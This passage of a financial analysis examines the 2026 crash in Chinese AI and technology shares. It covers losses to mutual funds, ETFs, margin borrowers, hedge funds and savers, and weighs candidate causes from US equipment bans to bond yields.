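China's mutual funds lost 1.53 trillion yuan (about $230 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than in any earlier quarter, as 曹 (2026) calculated in *从“越赚越赎”到“亏了敢买”，主动权益基金净赎回环比收窄66%*. They had made 1.94 trillion yuan in the second quarter, according to Caixin's *China Mutual Funds Swing to $287 Billion Profit on AI Stock Binge* (2026), so the funds' investors gained about 400 billion yuan overall across the six months. Many investors took their gains before the fall. In the second quarter, investors withdrew 248 billion more units from actively managed share funds than they bought, the largest net withdrawal in about five years.

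### Mutual funds that crowded into technology

At the end of June, active equity funds, whose managers choose which shares to buy, had 43.4 per cent of their shareholdings in electronics companies and 16.9 per cent in communications equipment, according to *A股7月收官,科技退潮消费逆势,资金避险还是风格切换?* (齐, 2026). The proportion in electronics had grown by 12 percentage points in three months, excluding the effect of rising prices, so managers were buying heavily close to the peak. The broker Shenwan Hongyuan treats 20 per cent in a single industry as a practical upper limit. To make room, managers had cut their holdings in food and drink companies, once their favourites, to 1.5 per cent.

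Much of the pressure on fund managers to buy AI shares came from performance rankings, because a manager who stayed with liquor companies risked losing clients. Caixin's *China's AI Frenzy Drives Massive Chasm in Mutual Fund Returns* (2026) reported that the best AI funds beat traditional ones by more than 200 percentage points in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, 243 funds at least doubled in value while 1,598 share funds lost money, according to 中国基金报's *半程收官，公募交出答卷* (2026).

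The table compares four of the leading active funds with funds that simply copy the two main technology indexes.

| Fund | Gain, first half of 2026 | Loss in July | 100 yuan invested in January, by late July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder Fubon Core Advantage | 184 per cent | More than 46 per cent (to 30 July) | About 153 yuan |
| Caitong Multi-Strategy Fuxin | 173 per cent | About 42 per cent | About 159 yuan |
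| Soochow Value Growth | More than 157 per cent | 49 per cent | At least 131 yuan |
| E Fund Supply Reform | About 138 per cent (estimate) | About 10 per cent (to 24 July) | About 214 yuan |
| Funds tracking the STAR 50 | 64 per cent | 26 per cent | About 122 yuan |
| Funds tracking ChiNext | 36 per cent | 23 per cent | About 104 yuan |

Savers who had owned these funds since January were still in profit. Anyone who bought one of the first three funds in the table after the half-year rankings came out, on the night of 30 June and the next morning, lost between 40 and 50 per cent in a month.

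Of the 203 active funds that had doubled by the end of June, only eight were still up by at least 100 per cent on 24 July, according to 周 (2026), in *年内翻倍基遭遇“7月团灭”！最高回撤44% 仅8只幸存者*. The 203 funds had lost an average of 26 per cent since the start of July. E Fund Supply Reform did much better, and 周 links this to its manager's decision to cut shares from 93 to 82 per cent of the fund in the second quarter. The cut can explain only a small part of the difference, because holding an extra 11 per cent of a fund in cash reduces its loss by about three percentage points when its shares fall by a quarter. The manager must also have owned different shares or sold more in July.

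Managers known for avoiding fashionable shares made some of the worst-timed purchases. Liu Yanchun of Invesco Great Wall bought shares in Innolight and other technology companies in the second quarter and sold long-held consumer and drug stocks. Liu's fund fell 28 per cent in July, according to *Chinese fund managers’ pursuit of AI plays backfires* (2026). Zhang Kun of E Fund, who once ran the mainland's largest share fund, also moved into AI but lost only 1.2 per cent that month. An index of the liquor makers that such managers had been selling rose almost 12 per cent.

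Funds then sold technology shares as prices fell, though less than headlines about a retreat suggest. *公募基金三季报披露收官 持仓版图浮现* (谢, 2026) reports that the value of their Innolight holding fell from about 180 billion yuan at the end of June to 96 billion at the end of September. Innolight's 29 per cent price fall in July would alone have cut it to about 128 billion, and later price falls and sales account for the rest. Funds that can mix shares and bonds still had 77 per cent of their money in shares, down from 81 per cent, and Innolight was still the largest holding of active funds. The main purchase was WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies.

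Several fund managers apologised to investors in their quarterly reports. Xie Hongcai of Guotai Fund wrote that crowding in technology had led to a brutal stampede (邱 and 温, 2026, *“在下跌里损失惨重”！基金经理排队道歉*).

Some funds shrank further because investors withdrew money. Ping An Technology Select lost 38 per cent in the third quarter, which alone would have reduced its assets from 16.1 billion yuan to about 10 billion. Withdrawals accounted for most of the further drop to 4.4 billion by the end of the quarter. Dacheng Technology Innovation shrank from about 25 billion yuan to 7.2 billion. The number of active equity funds larger than 10 billion yuan fell from 72 to 43.

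### Exchange-traded funds

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose units trade during the day like shares. Most ETFs track an index, so no manager decides to sell when prices drop, and holders lose almost exactly as much as the index does. In the third quarter the STAR 50 fell 30.7 per cent and ChiNext fell 27.8 per cent, the worst quarter ever for each index. Before fees, 100 yuan invested in January was worth 114 yuan at the end of September in a STAR 50 fund and 98 yuan in a ChiNext fund.

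Narrower ETFs rose and fell further. Penghua's fund of chip-equipment and materials companies on the STAR Market gained 171 per cent in the first half, the most of any index fund, according to 华尔街见闻's *基金年中业绩排行揭晓* (2026). It then lost 25.6 per cent in the five trading days to 16 July, according to 金融界's *科创50月内跌超16%，超300只科技基金近一月亏损，仍有资金进场抄底* (2026).

Even so, investors put large sums into stock funds as the market fell. These funds, which include most stock ETFs, lost 746 billion yuan in the third quarter, according to 中华网's *公募三季报* (2026). By 谢's figures they shrank by only about 240 billion, to 4.8 trillion, so investors must have added roughly 500 billion. Mixed funds lost a similar amount, 777 billion, but shrank by about 820 billion, so investors withdrew slightly more than they added. Some savers may have moved from disappointing managers to cheaper index funds. Part of the 500 billion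 came from state-backed investors, who were buying ETFs to support the market, so the figure is a poor measure of ordinary savers' confidence.

### Borrowing to buy shares

In margin trading, an investor borrows from a broker to buy shares, which serve as security for the loan. Until 30 November, an investor with 1 million yuan of their own could borrow up to another 1 million. In the table's example, an investor borrowed the full amount at the end of June, and the broker requires the shares to be worth at least 130 per cent of the loan, a common limit on the mainland. The table excludes interest.

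| Fall in share price | Value of shares (yuan) | Loan (yuan) | Investor's own money (yuan) | Shares as a percentage of loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| 20 per cent | 1,600,000 | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 160 |
| 35 per cent | 1,300,000 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 130 |
| 50 per cent | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 100 |

After a fall of 35 per cent, the investor has lost 70 per cent of their own money and reached the limit, so they must add cash or sell shares. To bring the shares back to 150 per cent of the loan by selling, they would have to sell 400,000 yuan's worth, almost a third of their holding, and use the proceeds to repay the loan. If many borrowers own the same shares, these sales push the price down and bring the next group of borrowers to the limit.

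A borrower who held the whole STAR 50 would have stayed within the limit in July, when the index fell 26 per cent, but crossed it by late October. Borrowing to buy individual shares was far riskier. In July, 431 mainland shares lost more than 40 per cent and 136 lost more than half, according to *7月431只A股跌超40%，科技调整后何时再回主线？* (魏, 2026). The memory-chip designer GigaDevice fell 54 per cent, so anyone who had borrowed the maximum to buy it at the end of June owed more than the shares were worth a month later.

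Margin loans peaked at about 3.01 trillion yuan on 25 June, three trading days before the STAR 50's highest close. They fell by 408 billion yuan in July, according to 王's *融资余额单月下降超4000亿，这一轮杠杆降到了哪一步？* (2026). Computer-hardware and chip shares accounted for half of the decline. The only larger monthly drop was 709 billion yuan in July 2015, when a much more indebted market crashed. By 3 December 2026 the loans stood at 2.20 trillion yuan, 27 per cent below the peak, according to 第一财经's *两市融资余额增加51.74亿元* (2026).

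It is hard to tell how much of this was forced selling. 王 reported that brokers had made more margin calls but had not seen large-scale forced sales. Yicai Global's *China's Margin Trading, Securities Lending Balance Drops Over USD93 Billion* (2026) cited people in the industry who said much the same in late October, because borrowers had bought at many different prices. Brokers have an interest in calming their clients, but the comparison with 2015 supports their account. Loans came to 4.27 per cent of the value of freely tradable shares at the 2015 peak, when many investors had also borrowed outside the regulated system, compared with 2.69 per cent at the end of July 2026. In 2015 the loans shrank by 37 per cent within 14 trading days, whereas in 2026 they had not fallen that far after five months.

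After July, the broker Huatai Securities judged too early that the pressure from forced sales had clearly eased. Borrowers have since repaid about another 390 billion yuan. The combined total of margin loans and borrowed shares fell for 13 trading days in a row up to 27 October, which fits the slow decline of the autumn better than the sudden drops of July.

The loans began to grow again on 1 December, a day after the exchanges relaxed the borrowing limit. They rose by 15.5 billion yuan that day, 第一财经's *两市融资余额增加155.32亿元* (2026) reported. An investor with 1 million yuan can now borrow 1.25 million, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Stock Exchanges Cut Margin Requirements Again to Boost Sluggish Market* (2026). Anyone who borrows that much will reach the 130 per cent limit after a fall of 28 per cent instead of 35.

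### Hedge funds and foreign investors

Hedge funds serve wealthy clients and have more freedom than mutual funds to hold cash or bet on falling prices. Some hedge funds that trade using computer models had followed the rally and lost heavily when it reversed. One fund at High-Flyer, the firm from which DeepSeek emerged, fell 15.7 per cent in the week to 17 July, according to Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds hit by AI-led selloff*. The STAR 50 fell slightly more that week.

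A few professionals had warned of a bubble before the peak. In June, Charles Wang, chairman of Shenzhen Dragon Pacific Capital Management, said Chinese AI shares were in a bubble "from a short-term perspective", though he still considered the market healthy in the long run, Business Recorder reported. Hunjin Capital sharply cut its holdings in the AI supply chain from June and had almost none left by the end of September. It expects the profitability of AI hardware to peak around 2027.

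Other warnings came too late to help. Yang Ruiwen, who works at the same mutual-fund company as Liu Yanchun, wrote in a second-quarter report that a partial bubble had appeared and that some share prices were beyond any traditional method of valuation. Funds publish those reports in July, when the fall was already well under way.

Several well-known hedge fund managers had double-digit losses in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Chinese hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October AI selloff*, which summarises investor letters Bloomberg had seen. Funds disagreed about what to do. Intewise Capital Management held about 74 per cent of its fund in cash, while Shanghai Visione Asset Management bought more shares as prices dropped.

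Foreign investors withdrew an estimated 90 billion yuan ($13.5 billion) through the trading link with Hong Kong in the third quarter, more than half of what they had put in between April and June, Free Press Journal reported. That was about 2 per cent of the 4 trillion yuan of mainland shares they owned in the first half, and less than a quarter of what Chinese margin borrowers repaid in July alone. Foreign selling may have hurt confidence, but it was too small to have caused the crash. Asian funds still held more Chinese shares than their benchmarks call for in October, after three months of selling, according to HSBC research cited in the Reuters analysis.

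### Small investors

Small investors mostly kept their money in funds. Net withdrawals from active equity funds in the third quarter were 85 billion units, two thirds less than in the second, even though the average fund had gone from a gain of 21.9 per cent to a loss of 12.3 per cent. One investor in their late twenties or thirties, by then down more than 30 per cent, had bought more as prices fell and told 曹 that a loss only counted once you sold.

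Economists call this common behaviour the disposition effect. People sell investments that have risen, to enjoy the gain, and keep those that have fallen, to avoid admitting a mistake. 曹's figures closely match this pattern. Of the 863 funds that attracted money in the second quarter and lost value in the third, 47 per cent attracted still more money in the third. Investors bought a net 81 million units of Bosera Technology Driven in one quarter, when its value roughly doubled, and 329 million in the next, when it lost 36 per cent.

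This patience probably prevented a wave of fund withdrawals in the summer, but it may also hold back a recovery. A wealth adviser told 曹 that people are most likely to sell when they have just recovered their money or are close to doing so. If that is right, many people who bought in May and June will sell as prices approach what they paid.

Small investors did best where they won shares in a new listing. Successful applicants for CXMT had to pay 33.3 billion yuan for their shares on 20 July, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 21)* (2026). At the end of October the shares were worth about 160 billion yuan, a gain of nearly 130 billion for those who had kept them. Lotteries decide who gets such shares, however, and only a small minority of applicants received any. Savers lost far more in active equity funds, 890 billion yuan in the third quarter.

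### Cautious savers, wealth products and bonds

Technology losses also reached people who had tried to avoid that kind of risk. A fund of funds buys units in other funds instead of shares, and banks and fund companies often sell it as a simple, diversified choice. One run by Bank of Communications' fund company lost 28 per cent in July, according to 任 (2026), in *7月市场遭遇深度回调，多只FOF单月回撤近30%，硬科技还行不行？*. The funds it owned had mostly bought the same optical-module and chip companies, so spreading the money among several managers gave little protection. The month's best performer, a retirement fund with holdings in food, insurance and delivery companies, gained 3.6 per cent.

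Such extreme cases were unusual. In the third quarter, funds of funds that mainly hold shares lost an average of 15.2 per cent, and those that mainly hold bonds lost 0.8 per cent (任, 2026, *三季度FOF规模小幅下降 重仓纯债基金并加仓指数型债基*). Funds of funds held 301 billion yuan in total, less than 1 per cent of the mutual-fund industry.

Bond funds lost 18.8 billion yuan in the same quarter even though bond prices rose, probably because some of them also own shares or convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. The loss was tiny for a category worth 12.7 trillion yuan. The category grew by 4 per cent, so savers evidently still saw bond funds as a refuge.

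The strain worsened in the autumn. By the end of November, selling was weighing on bonds and other wealth products, and investors were asking the government for more help, according to trend's *China greift in Börsen ein* (2026). The hedge fund iFund Asset Management told clients that shares, bonds and commodities had all fallen together. "All-weather" funds hold a mix of these because one usually rises when another falls, and iFund said this approach had stopped working.

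Wang Yapei, a portfolio manager at Zijie Private Fund, feared that further falls could damage China's $5.3 trillion wealth-management industry. Many households buy wealth-management products as a substitute for bank deposits. If they see losses and withdraw, managers have to sell bonds to pay them, which lowers the value of other savers' products. Wang also said that a sluggish share market hurts the economy by weakening consumption. Nomura had already cut its forecast for China's fourth-quarter growth from 4.6 to 4.4 per cent, partly because of the market's decline.

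### New listings

Companies had raised $37 billion through new mainland listings by mid-October, already the highest annual total in three years, Free Press Journal reported, citing Bloomberg data. Technology companies raised more than a third of it. The year's total does not reflect the crash because some of the largest technology companies listed in the first weeks of the decline, when investors still expected a quick recovery.

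Some investors blamed CXMT's huge offering for the fall, but it could plausibly explain only a day or two of selling, as people sold other shares to pay for the new ones. On the day that small investors paid, large sell orders in technology hardware exceeded large buy orders by more than 23 billion yuan, according to Caixin. But the 33.3 billion yuan that small investors owed was less than 2 per cent of a normal day's trading in July. The STAR 50 had already lost 22 per cent before the payment was due, and it rose about 4 per cent in the week of the payment.

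Innolight's Hong Kong debut on 30 July was the first clear sign that buyers of new shares could lose money too. The company had issued its prospectus on 22 July, just before its existing shares in Shenzhen plunged. Within hours of the debut, the new shares were 8 per cent below their offer price, though ChinaTechNews reported a fall of 5 per cent.

Buyers of CXMT and Unitree were better protected because both companies sold their shares for far less than investors were willing to pay. Innolight could not easily do the same. Its shares already traded in Shenzhen, and a deep discount in Hong Kong would have transferred value from existing shareholders to new ones.

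The timing of the offering was good for Innolight. Its Shenzhen shares fell roughly another 40 per cent between the end of July and late October. If its Hong Kong shares fell as much, the same offering would have raised about HK$30 billion in October instead of HK$53.4 billion.

At the start of August, the broker Zhongtai Securities still expected new listings to speed up and to support technology shares by giving them more weight in the indexes. Yangtze Memory, which makes the flash chips that store data in phones and computers, had just completed the first stage of preparing to list. By the end of November, investors were saying that the slump had abruptly halted plans to bring more technology and AI companies to market, trend reported. The article does not name any company that had postponed, shrunk or withdrawn an offering.

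Hong Hao, chief investment officer of Lotus Asset Management in Hong Kong, predicted in October that the sell-off would "put a stop" to many companies' attempts to list. This seems likely in Hong Kong, where Innolight's buyers lost money on the first day. On the mainland, a company could probably still find buyers if it priced its shares as cheaply as CXMT did, but its founders and early investors would have to accept a much lower valuation than in June. Companies with enough cash have good reason to wait. A company that needs money sooner may have to sell a larger stake, borrow, or spend less on research.

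## What caused the selling

The Reuters analysis of late October found no obvious trigger for the crash. Traders told the agency that high prices, tax bills and the threat of the United States or other countries banning Chinese equipment from data centres had all contributed, The Straits Times reported. The brokers and fund managers Zhang interviewed in mid-July had instead blamed profit-taking, CXMT's huge share offering and fear that the US Federal Reserve would tighten policy. The two accounts have only one reason in common, which is that prices had risen a great deal.

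The STAR 50 reached its highest close on 30 June, so later news may have deepened the fall but cannot have started it. Which companies fell is also evidence of the cause, because a ban on optical modules should hurt Innolight much more than Cambricon, and weak consumer spending should hurt neither much.

Same-day explanations for a market fall deserve some suspicion. When the STAR 50 lost 6.9 per cent on 19 August, China Economic Review attributed the fall to disappointing company results. Business Standard's *Chinese stocks fall sharply as chipmakers lead selloff* (2026) blamed rising government bond yields, persistent inflation and fear of disrupted energy supplies.

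### The worldwide sell-off in AI shares

A fall in AI shares abroad can lower the prices of Chinese AI shares because some funds own both and sell some of each when they cut risk. It can also be a sign that American companies will spend less on data centres, which would reduce sales at Innolight and Eoptolink.

Falls in foreign markets fit the dates better than any other outside event. South Korea's market plunged two trading days before the STAR 50 peaked, and American chip shares fell overnight before the index's first large drop, on 2 July. But mainland technology shares had quickly made up their June loss, and the STAR 50 was already slipping on 1 July, before that American session opened. The foreign falls probably turned a small decline into a steep one, but they do not explain why it began when it did.

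They explain the depth of the crash less well. On days of foreign shocks, such as 2 July and 6 November, the STAR 50 fell about as much as American technology shares. A 40 per cent loss would have required American shares to fall a long way and stay down, but the Nasdaq set a record in early October and was only 6 per cent below it when Reuters published its analysis. Free Press Journal called the STAR 50 the worst-performing major technology index in the world over the half-year to date. In late November the equivalent indexes in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea were all still up for 2026, according to Faisal.

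Most of the mainland's losses up to 20 October must have had Chinese causes, because the STAR 50 had by then lost nearly 40 per cent and the Nasdaq almost nothing. China Economic Review described the losses in early August as part of a wider global pullback in technology shares, which was reasonable at the time, but it still wrote of a global retreat from AI investments in its review of 20 October.

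### New listings and share sales

A large share offering pushes down the prices of other stocks if investors sell them to pay for it. The sums raised in 2026 were small compared with trading volume. Companies had raised $37 billion through new mainland listings by mid-October, about an eighth of one day's trading at August volumes.

The strongest evidence for this cause comes from the last week of July, when CXMT listed and Innolight's Hong Kong shares began trading. On 28 July, the day after CXMT's debut, Cambricon and GigaDevice fell sharply. Some managers may well have sold those shares to make room for CXMT, which had become one of the largest companies on the market. But Innolight and Eoptolink, which do not make memory chips, fell further that day than either. The STAR 50 was also already deep in a bear market.

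Share sales worried investors again on 24 August, when Alibaba raised $10.2 billion by placing new shares in Hong Kong. The Shanghai Composite fell 0.7 per cent and a broad ChiNext index fell 3.5 per cent, according to China Money Network's *Alibaba’s $10.2 Billion Share Placement Triggers Tech Sell-Off* (2026). Business Standard's *China stocks fall as tech shares come under pressure* (2026) reported that Yangtze Memory's fundraising plans had also worried investors, and listed SMIC, Cambricon, Hygon, Innolight and Eoptolink among the main losers.

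The share sale probably took little cash out of Shanghai, because the shares were offered in Hong Kong. China Money Network says investors sold because the offering revived worries about how much companies must spend to stay competitive in AI. That is a sensible reason to sell Alibaba, but an odd reason to sell Cambricon and Hygon, which make the kind of processors companies would buy with that money. The STAR 50 ended that week slightly higher than it started.

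### Tax bills

Reuters did not say which tax bills the traders were referring to. Two tax campaigns were under way in 2026, one aimed at companies and the other at rich families.

Local authorities were ordering listed companies to pay corporate income tax they had underpaid, plus late fees. Julie Zhang (2026), in *China's tax crackdown*, counted at least 80 companies with such orders by 2 July, compared with 89 in all of 2025. Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, linked the increase to pressure on the government's budget. In one of the better-known cases, the Chinese subsidiary of the cancer-drug developer BeOne Medicines agreed to pay about 446 million yuan ($66 million).

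This campaign began well before the peak, so it could have contributed to the selling, but it mostly affected companies other than those whose shares fell. Most of the cases were in pharmaceuticals, new materials, chemicals, environmental protection, farming and information technology. Drug makers' shares were among those that rose on 1 and 2 July, while chip shares were falling. Eighty companies are also a small part of a market with several thousand, and the orders had been going out throughout the spring rally. Investors may have feared that the campaign would spread to technology companies with large profits, but in that case shares in the industries that were already paying should have fallen first.

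The second campaign was a 20 per cent tax on offshore trusts, in which many Chinese founders keep their shares. By early August it had set off a scramble for cash among very rich families and their advisers in Hong Kong and Singapore, according to IANS's *China's tax move on offshore trusts spurs asset-selling spree* (2026). The government allowed 90 days to pay the tax, and a founder short of cash might have to sell shares.

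China Money Network's *China’s Tax Changes Spark Concerns of Founder Share Sales* (2026) reported that a co-founder of the restaurant chain Haidilao frightened investors by selling $350 million of its shares, and the price fell 13 per cent. Investors were also watching companies including the sportswear maker Li Ning, the drinks chain Guming, the property developer Sunac and the electronics maker Xiaomi. Only Xiaomi is a technology company, and there was no sign that its founder was about to sell. All of these companies are listed in Hong Kong, where the main index rose in the months when the STAR 50 fell fastest. The trust tax may have lowered the share prices of a few founder-led companies in the autumn, but it is very unlikely to have moved chip shares in Shanghai.

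### American barriers to Chinese equipment

On 8 June, Washington took its first step against several of the companies in the crash when the Pentagon updated its list of "Chinese military companies". To qualify, a company must engage in commercial activity and operate directly or indirectly in the United States, according to the Department of Defense's notice (2026). TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) reported that the new list included CXMT, Yangtze Memory, SMIC and Innolight. The additions included Alibaba, Baidu and Unitree, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

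The list restricts purchases for the Pentagon but does not stop ordinary American companies from buying Innolight's modules. The procurement ban took effect on 30 June, the day of the STAR 50's highest close, but this is probably a coincidence. Investors had known about the list for three weeks, during which the index rose by about a third. They also kept buying shares in companies on the list. CXMT and Unitree both rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading, in July and August.

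The second set of measures came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator. It keeps a Covered List of equipment and services that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. Under the notice that the FCC (2026) published on 28 July, equipment on the list cannot receive the FCC authorisation that new models need. In a statement on that day's action, the FCC said that shops may generally keep importing and selling models it has already approved, and that owners may keep using them.

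The FCC tightened these rules several times around the market's peak:

- On 26 June it moved to bar imports of all equipment from companies on the list, including older models that it had approved before listing them, according to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026).
- On 1 July it announced a plan to cover parts as well as finished products, Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components* reported.
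- On 22 July it voted to bar devices that contain key hardware from the listed Chinese companies, according to CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026).
- On 28 July it added foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots to the list.

The first three dates are close to the July falls, but the list named none of the chip, optical or robot companies in the crash. The Chinese equipment makers it named were Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The list of 28 July also did not include optical transceivers, the FCC's term for the modules that Innolight and Eoptolink make. The robot rule does affect Unitree, although it covers robots from every foreign country and lets the Pentagon grant exceptions. It was already in force when Unitree listed in August and buyers paid that extraordinary first-day price.

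The main threat to the optical companies became public on 4 August, when Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceivers and hoped to publish it in 2026. The sources warned that the regulator could still change or shelve it. Existing models would stay on sale, but data centres are moving to faster modules, so the ban would cost Innolight more with each generation.

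Investors believed the report. Innolight's shares fell as much as 16 per cent, and Eoptolink's also fell (Stanciuc, 2026, *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*). The companies tried to calm their shareholders (Li, 2026, *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off*). Meanwhile, shares in their American competitors rose. Among these transceiver makers, Lumentum gained 7 per cent, Coherent 11 per cent and Applied Optoelectronics 18 per cent. These opposite moves make it very likely that the threatened FCC ban caused the selling, and the evidence for this cause is more direct than for any other.

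The effect was narrow, since the STAR 50 rose that same week. Optical shares had already fallen about as much on 28 July, a week before the report, and roughly half of Innolight's total fall to late October came in July.

The threatened ban accounts for roughly two and a half percentage points, at most, of the CSI 300's 20 per cent fall. This estimate assumes that Eoptolink's shares followed the same path as Innolight's, and that the threat caused the whole fall in both after July. The two companies made up 7.8 per cent of the index during the rally. MetaX and Moore Threads, which sell their processors in China, lost about half their value without any such threat to their sales.

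The ban was still a draft in the autumn. Lee and Cheng (2026) reported in mid-September, in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*, that the modules had so far escaped restrictions. On 10 November the ban was still under consideration, and Microsoft was lobbying the White House against it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*.

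American buyers have good reason to object to a ban on Chinese optical transceivers, since Chinese companies make about two thirds of the world's supply. Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* quotes an equipment vendor as saying that nobody was making transceivers in the United States "at any volume". Vendors thought even a rushed effort to build factories there would take two to three years. It was also unclear whether a ban would cover only finished modules or also the lasers inside them. A narrow ban, or none, therefore remains quite possible, and in either case the shares could recover some of their losses.

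### American limits on chips for Chinese developers

Separate American rules restrict what Chinese companies can buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, relaxed one of them in January. BIS had normally refused licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review instead.

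On 31 May the bureau clarified how the controls apply abroad. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips are going (BIS, 2026). A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the rule by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia, but it could still rent computing power from a data centre that someone else owned.

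BIS moved to close that route on 16 November with an interim final rule (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS said posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion" (ChinaTechNews, *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips*, 2026). It also covers certain access to computing power at overseas data centres (EconoTimes, *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers*, 2026), a provision aimed at Chinese companies' remote use of chips (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

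Faisal writes that the controls took effect on 19 November, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a 90-day delay, which would put the start in mid-February 2027. Both could be right if the licences for the five countries came first and the data-centre rules follow.

Whichever date is correct, the rule came more than four months after the peak. The May guidance came before the peak, but the STAR 50 rose by a quarter in the following month. The rule could have deepened the late-November losses of companies that rent computing power, and Alibaba cited new American limits on chips abroad when it said it might build fewer data centres. Faisal reported that Julia Pan of the broker UOB Kay Hian thought technology shares would "stay stuck" while access to chips remained so limited.

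The rule should help Chinese chip makers, though, because developers who cannot rent Nvidia's processors have more reason to buy Cambricon's or to have chips made at SMIC. But SMIC fell 7.6 per cent on 25 November, the same day Z.AI's shares dropped. If investors had thought chip access was the main problem, they would have treated the two companies differently.

### China's own draft controls

The Reuters analysis also attributes the crash to worries about "curbs on Chinese exports". The phrase could mean foreign barriers to Chinese goods or Beijing's own limits on what companies may sell abroad. The first meaning fits the article much better, because the only curbs it discusses elsewhere are foreign bans on Chinese data-centre equipment, and it gives Washington's moves as part of the reason for the fall in Innolight and Eoptolink. In The Straits Times, the words link to a story about China's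 plans for AI export controls, which suggests the second meaning, but the newspaper may have added the link to the agency's text.

It also fits the dates better. China's commerce ministry published its draft on 16 October, when the STAR 50 had already lost nearly 40 per cent. The draft would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreign customers use it through a website, an app or an API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

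Much of what Chinese developers sell abroad falls outside these terms. Z.AI earns most of its revenue through an API and has released many of its models openly. Its shares had already fallen by more than half when the draft appeared. The controls might matter more in future, for instance to a developer that wants to install a new private model in a foreign customer's data centre.

### Bond yields and oil

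When safe bonds pay more, investors want a higher return from shares too, and prices fall most for shares in companies whose profits lie furthest in the future. If investors' required return rises from 4 to 5 per cent a year, they will pay about 1 per cent less for a profit due next year, 9 per cent less for one due in ten years and 17 per cent less for one due in twenty. High oil prices add to this effect by raising inflation, which makes central banks slower to cut interest rates.

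This pressure lasted throughout the crash. Investors were already worried about the Federal Reserve by mid-July, and China Economic Review cited rising global bond yields as one reason for the losses in late September. In late October, Brent crude, the main international oil price, was above $111 a barrel and ten-year US government bonds yielded nearly 5 per cent, according to *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion*.

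Yields and oil probably made a bad autumn somewhat worse. Higher yields would also explain why the most expensive shares fell most, but even in the twenty-year example they account for less than half of the STAR 50's loss. Fear of the Federal Reserve had already weighed on Hong Kong in the first half of the year, while the STAR 50 rose 64 per cent. Chinese bond prices rose in the third quarter, so yields in China were falling, and mainland investors own nearly all of the mainland market.

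### Weak demand and company results

There is good evidence that spending in China is weak, which lowers the profits of companies that sell there. China Economic Review reported that industrial profits grew 4.2 per cent in the year to August, down from 11.2 per cent in July, because weak demand and excess capacity made it hard to raise prices. Household consumption and property investment lagged behind exports and industrial production.

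There are two problems with blaming this crash on weak demand. Industrial profits were still growing fast in July, when chip shares had their worst month, and the economy grew slightly faster in the third quarter (4.5 per cent) than in the second (4.3 per cent). The losses also weren't concentrated in the companies that weak demand would be expected to hurt most. On 28 September, the first trading day after the August profit figures came out, chip and communications-equipment shares were among the biggest losers, while some consumer companies held up. Between 24 August and 19 October the CSI 300 fell 8.5 per cent, but the Shanghai Composite, which has more banks and older industries, fell less than 4 per cent. Weak demand seems to have left investors with few attractive places to move their money, which may be why the market as a whole did not recover.

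Disappointing results cannot have started the fall in share prices, because the first came in August, after it had begun. They did lower some share prices, including CXMT's in October.

### How well the evidence supports each cause

None of the outside events listed could have caused a 40 per cent fall alone. Investors taking profits at very high prices probably contributed more than any of those events, and borrowers who had to repay loans added to the selling. That would explain why Reuters could find no trigger, since a market that has risen by a third in under three weeks can start falling on quite ordinary news.

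The table ranks the outside causes, with the best supported first. The threatened transceiver ban has the strongest evidence of an effect on any single group of shares, but it ranks second because it surfaced five weeks after the peak and affected few companies. The order of the middle rows is less certain than the order of the top two and bottom three.

| Rank | Cause | Timing | Company-level falls |
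|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worldwide AI sell-off | Just before the peak and two days after it | Chip and optical shares fell most, but far more than foreign ones |
| 2 | US moves against Chinese equipment | Pentagon list in June; transceiver threat in August | Strong fit for Innolight and Eoptolink, weak for others |
| 3 | Disappointing results | From August | Fit for CXMT and Tencent, but not for the processor makers |
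| 4 | Bond yields and oil | Before and throughout the fall | Expensive shares fell most, though Chinese yields fell |
| 5 | New listings and share sales | Mainly late July and 24 August | Chip shares fell for a few days |
| 6 | Weak domestic demand | Before and throughout the fall | Consumer shares held up better than chip shares |
| 7 | US limits on chip access | Main rule in November | Possible fit for Alibaba and Z.AI; SMIC should have gained |
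| 8 | Tax bills | Back taxes before the peak; trust tax by August | Mostly other industries, and drug makers rose in early July |
| 9 | China's draft export controls | 16 October | Little effect on chip makers or on sales through an API |

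## How the Chinese government responded

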